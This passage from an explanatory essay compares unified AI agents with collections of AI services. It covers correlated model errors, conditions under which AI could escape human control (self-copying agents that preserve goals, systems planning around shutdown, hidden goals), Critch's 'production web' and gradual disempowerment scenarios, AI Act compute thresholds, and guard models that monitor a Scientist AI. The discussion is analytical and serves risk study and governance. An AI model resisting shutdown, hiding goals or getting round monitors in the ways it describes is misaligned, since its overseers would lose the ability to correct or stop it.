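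| Accident | No | A fault affects everything the agent does | Errors can pass from part to part, or strike every part that runs on the same model |
| Loss of control | Yes | One system has both the goal and the means | The goal and the means can be in different parts |
| Harm from interaction | No | Arises when the agent deals with other systems | Can also arise among the system's own parts |

### Misuse and accidents

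Dividing a general system into services gives little protection against misuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe by itself.

With accidents, the way people connect the parts affects how errors spread. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot looks up the dates and venue, then passes an accurate request to a booking agent, but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with a field for the departure airport would have prevented this, because the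 booking agent would have noticed the blank and asked.

Later agents often build on an early error instead of correcting it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of agent teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the other agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Tools that share a model can also fail together. Suppose a thousand shops use AI to fill in a new customs form, and any given model has a 1% chance of misunderstanding it. If every shop uses a different model and the errors are independent, about ten shops will get the form wrong. If they all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that no shop gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The average is ten in both cases, but a port can deal with ten bad forms much more easily than with a thousand.

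Stein warns that a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it, and that many financial agents withdrawing money at the same time could cause something like a bank run. Stein also says these harms are still mostly theoretical.

Using different models helps, though less than the example suggests. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that the error can also be hard to spot, because a supervisor who sees several agents confidently agree concludes that the checks are working. A unified agent serving all thousand shops would have the same weakness, so for this kind of accident the number of independent models matters more than the number of agents.

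### What loss of control requires

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (their term for ways to act on the world) to escape human control. All three are matters of degree. They think that removing any one of them would prevent most forms of the danger.

Other conditions concern the system's surroundings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes persistence and weak safeguards among the conditions for an AI acting on its own to cause an existential catastrophe. It also insists that anyone predicting such a catastrophe must explain each step, including why people could not stop the process or recover from it.

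These conditions are hard to meet all at once. The system must keep pursuing something people don't want and be able to plan around their attempts to stop it. It needs access to money, computers or people who will act for it. It must also keep working when someone switches off part of it, and the people watching must fail to notice or act in time. The July agents came close to meeting most of these conditions for eleven days, but investigators found no evidence of an aim that would have outlasted the exercise.

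No single program has to meet every condition. In the model-run shop, the goal may be in a file of notes, the planning ability in the model and the access in the payment tool. The owner can stop the shop by removing any one of these, unless something else can take its place. A unified agent that can copy itself is protected in a similar way, because a copy can replace it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that such an agent might preserve a set of goals, in which case any copy with those goals would do.

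### The production web

Interactions among AI systems can cause harm just as severe even if no system goes rogue. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines how ordinary competition among automated companies could lead to human extinction.

The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that it can manage staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade with one another, because they can make deals faster than companies run by people. With the help of robotic manufacturers, they become a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company's software learns to do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a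 few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous payments.

People have few complaints at this stage because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so regulators lose the records needed for an audit. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

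Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where the others keep going if one person wanders off, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Correcting or shutting down a single company's AI might likewise achieve little, because a competitor would take its place, so Critch would also try to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

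Readers objected that the companies in the story seem misaligned in the ordinary way. An AI that really served its shareholders could compete just as hard and still give them the proceeds. It would work as hard to secure food and oxygen for them as to build factories, and it would warn its board about where things were heading.

Critch replied that each board would already have told its AI to act faster than the board could follow, because rival boards had done so. Each AI would do what its board asked while making trade-offs that every board regretted. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

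That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the small failures. The rest of the reply is stronger, but the disaster it describes depends on people failing to reach an agreement that nearly all of them would want. People do sometimes fail at this, as arms races show. The production web is therefore a plausible way for a collection of systems to do enormous harm without becoming one agent, but it doesn't show that well-aligned systems would probably cause such harm.

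### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more general argument that doesn't depend on one chain of events. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. A company has to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

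If AI does the work, those reasons weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' support less, and a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' work. The losses can reinforce one another, because companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable for a long time while their share of decisions shrinks. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

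This kind of loss of control does not require an AI that seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts risks by their causes, classifies it as unintentional and multi-agent because no single agent or event causes it.

The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raise the main objection, which is that somebody still owns the machines. In an economy that produces $100, workers might receive $60 and owners of capital $40. If AI then takes over all the work and triples output, wages fall to nothing and the owners receive $300. Families that lived on wages are ruined unless they own shares or the government redistributes the money. The notes conclude that if AI does what its developers want, the likely result is extreme concentration of power rather than everyone losing it. Their explicit guess is that everyone losing power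 despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Another question in the notes is why a few dozen political leaders and chief executives with truthful AI advisers would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* addresses a broader version of this idea, in which every person has a loyal AI, and argues that such representatives would help only marginally because states and corporations also pursue goals of their own.

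Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the scenario because all its feedback loops push society towards disaster and no one meaningfully resists. People who expect to lose their jobs and influence are likely to organize, vote and perhaps fight, which could slow the process or change its direction. Jedlička warns that the expectation of powerful AI could cause serious upheaval before such AI exists.

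The objection about owners is persuasive against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little comfort to people who own nothing.

### One owner for all the services

Suppose one company owns every service in Drexler's pool, including the forecasting and pricing tools that all lamp shops use and the service that develops new tools. Each service does a bounded job and stops, but the company's owner has lasting goals and can assign those jobs for decades. Together, the owner and the services would have general abilities and one set of objectives, much like a unified agent whose goals come from a person.

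Drexler's design leaves lasting goals to people. That reduces the danger from AI with goals of its own, but it doesn't limit what an owner may want. In the past, anyone who sought great power needed many helpers, and some could refuse. If AI services replace those helpers, whether they refuse depends on how the developer trained the models, and in this case the developer is also the owner.

Single ownership makes oversight easier, since one organization can inspect and stop the whole pool. Dividing the pool among many owners spreads power but leaves nobody able to stop all of it. The central market authority that Tomašev and colleagues propose faces the same trade-off.

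### What to assess

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to individual models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and may consider their autonomy and the tools they can use.

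A computing threshold is easy to apply, and it identifies a responsible company. But it measures the computation used to train each model, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a collection. Two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train are both below the threshold, even if an owner connects them and the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. A thousand copies of one model count the same as a single copy. The Act's separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, do apply to the finished product.

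The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues, which Australia's industry department funded, starts from the interactions instead. It sorts systems by the minimum governance that the agents have in common:

- **Singular governance:** one organization controls every agent, as in the lamp shop with its own five tools.
- **Federated governance:** several organizations accept shared rules, as when the shop's agent trades on a marketplace.
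- **Open environments:** no central authority governs the agents, as when the shop's model hires an unknown customs agent on the internet.

A system can change category without its owner noticing. If a customer sends a shopping agent to the lamp shop's chatbot, the shop is now dealing with an agent it doesn't control. The framework helps the owner see which safeguards are still available, and it is better than the Act at showing where one developer's actions won't be enough. Unlike the Act, it can't compel a developer to do anything, and it makes no policy recommendations.

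Stein proposes monitoring the tools as well as the models, and tried this in a project with British financial authorities. Tools can change quickly, so an assessment of a deployed system may soon be out of date. The share of new tool packages showing signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

Each level of assessment can reveal something the others miss. Tests of a model show which abilities a scaffold could use. Only a test of the deployed system can show whether it stops when its owner forbids something, because the same model can power a harmless router or a persistent orchestrator. Shen and colleagues' consultancies show why teams need their own tests. Price wars and production webs appear only at the network level. For loss of control, the deployed system is probably the most useful thing to test first, and to test again whenever its tools or permissions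 change.

### Keeping abilities apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023, revised 2025) proposes stopping developers from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, a combination he considers dangerous. A system can lack one of these properties, as with a self-driving car that is autonomous and skilled but not general, or a chatbot that is general and skilled but doesn't act alone. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that society should still build many other forms of AI, as long as AI remains a human tool.

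Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories about the causes of what it observes. The other estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The lamp shop's owner could ask whether December sales will exceed 140 and get back 0.6. Each well-posed question has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so an ideal version cannot choose an answer for its effect on the owner. This addresses Yudkowsky's example of the patient.

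Predictions can still affect events. If the shop published a forecast of a shortage, customers might rush to buy lamps and cause one. The designers would therefore ask how likely a shortage would be if nobody saw the forecast. They would also give the system no memory between questions. To discourage hidden goals, they would favour simpler theories. A theory that needed ten extra bits of instructions would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely before the system considered the evidence. Real neural networks only approximate this ideal, and Bengio and colleagues say the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

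A scaffold could undo either separation. For example, a script could ask the Scientist AI what a manager trying to maximize December's profit would do next, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The script would supply the goal, the memory and the ability to act, and the shop would have an agent again. Aguirre's limit would likewise have to cover the assembled system and not only the model, because a chatbot becomes autonomous when someone adds a loop and tools.

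To address this danger, Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the chance that an answer or action would cause harm, and block it if the estimate is too high. That copy must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

Such a guard could stop many bad actions, but the risk it allows per action must depend on how often the system acts. If it allows any action with up to a 0.1% chance of serious harm, an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions at that limit has about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. The guard would also need to examine whole plans, because a fake discount can consist of steps that each look acceptable. An owner who wants more profit could leave the guard out, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues say that technical safeguards also need laws and international treaties.
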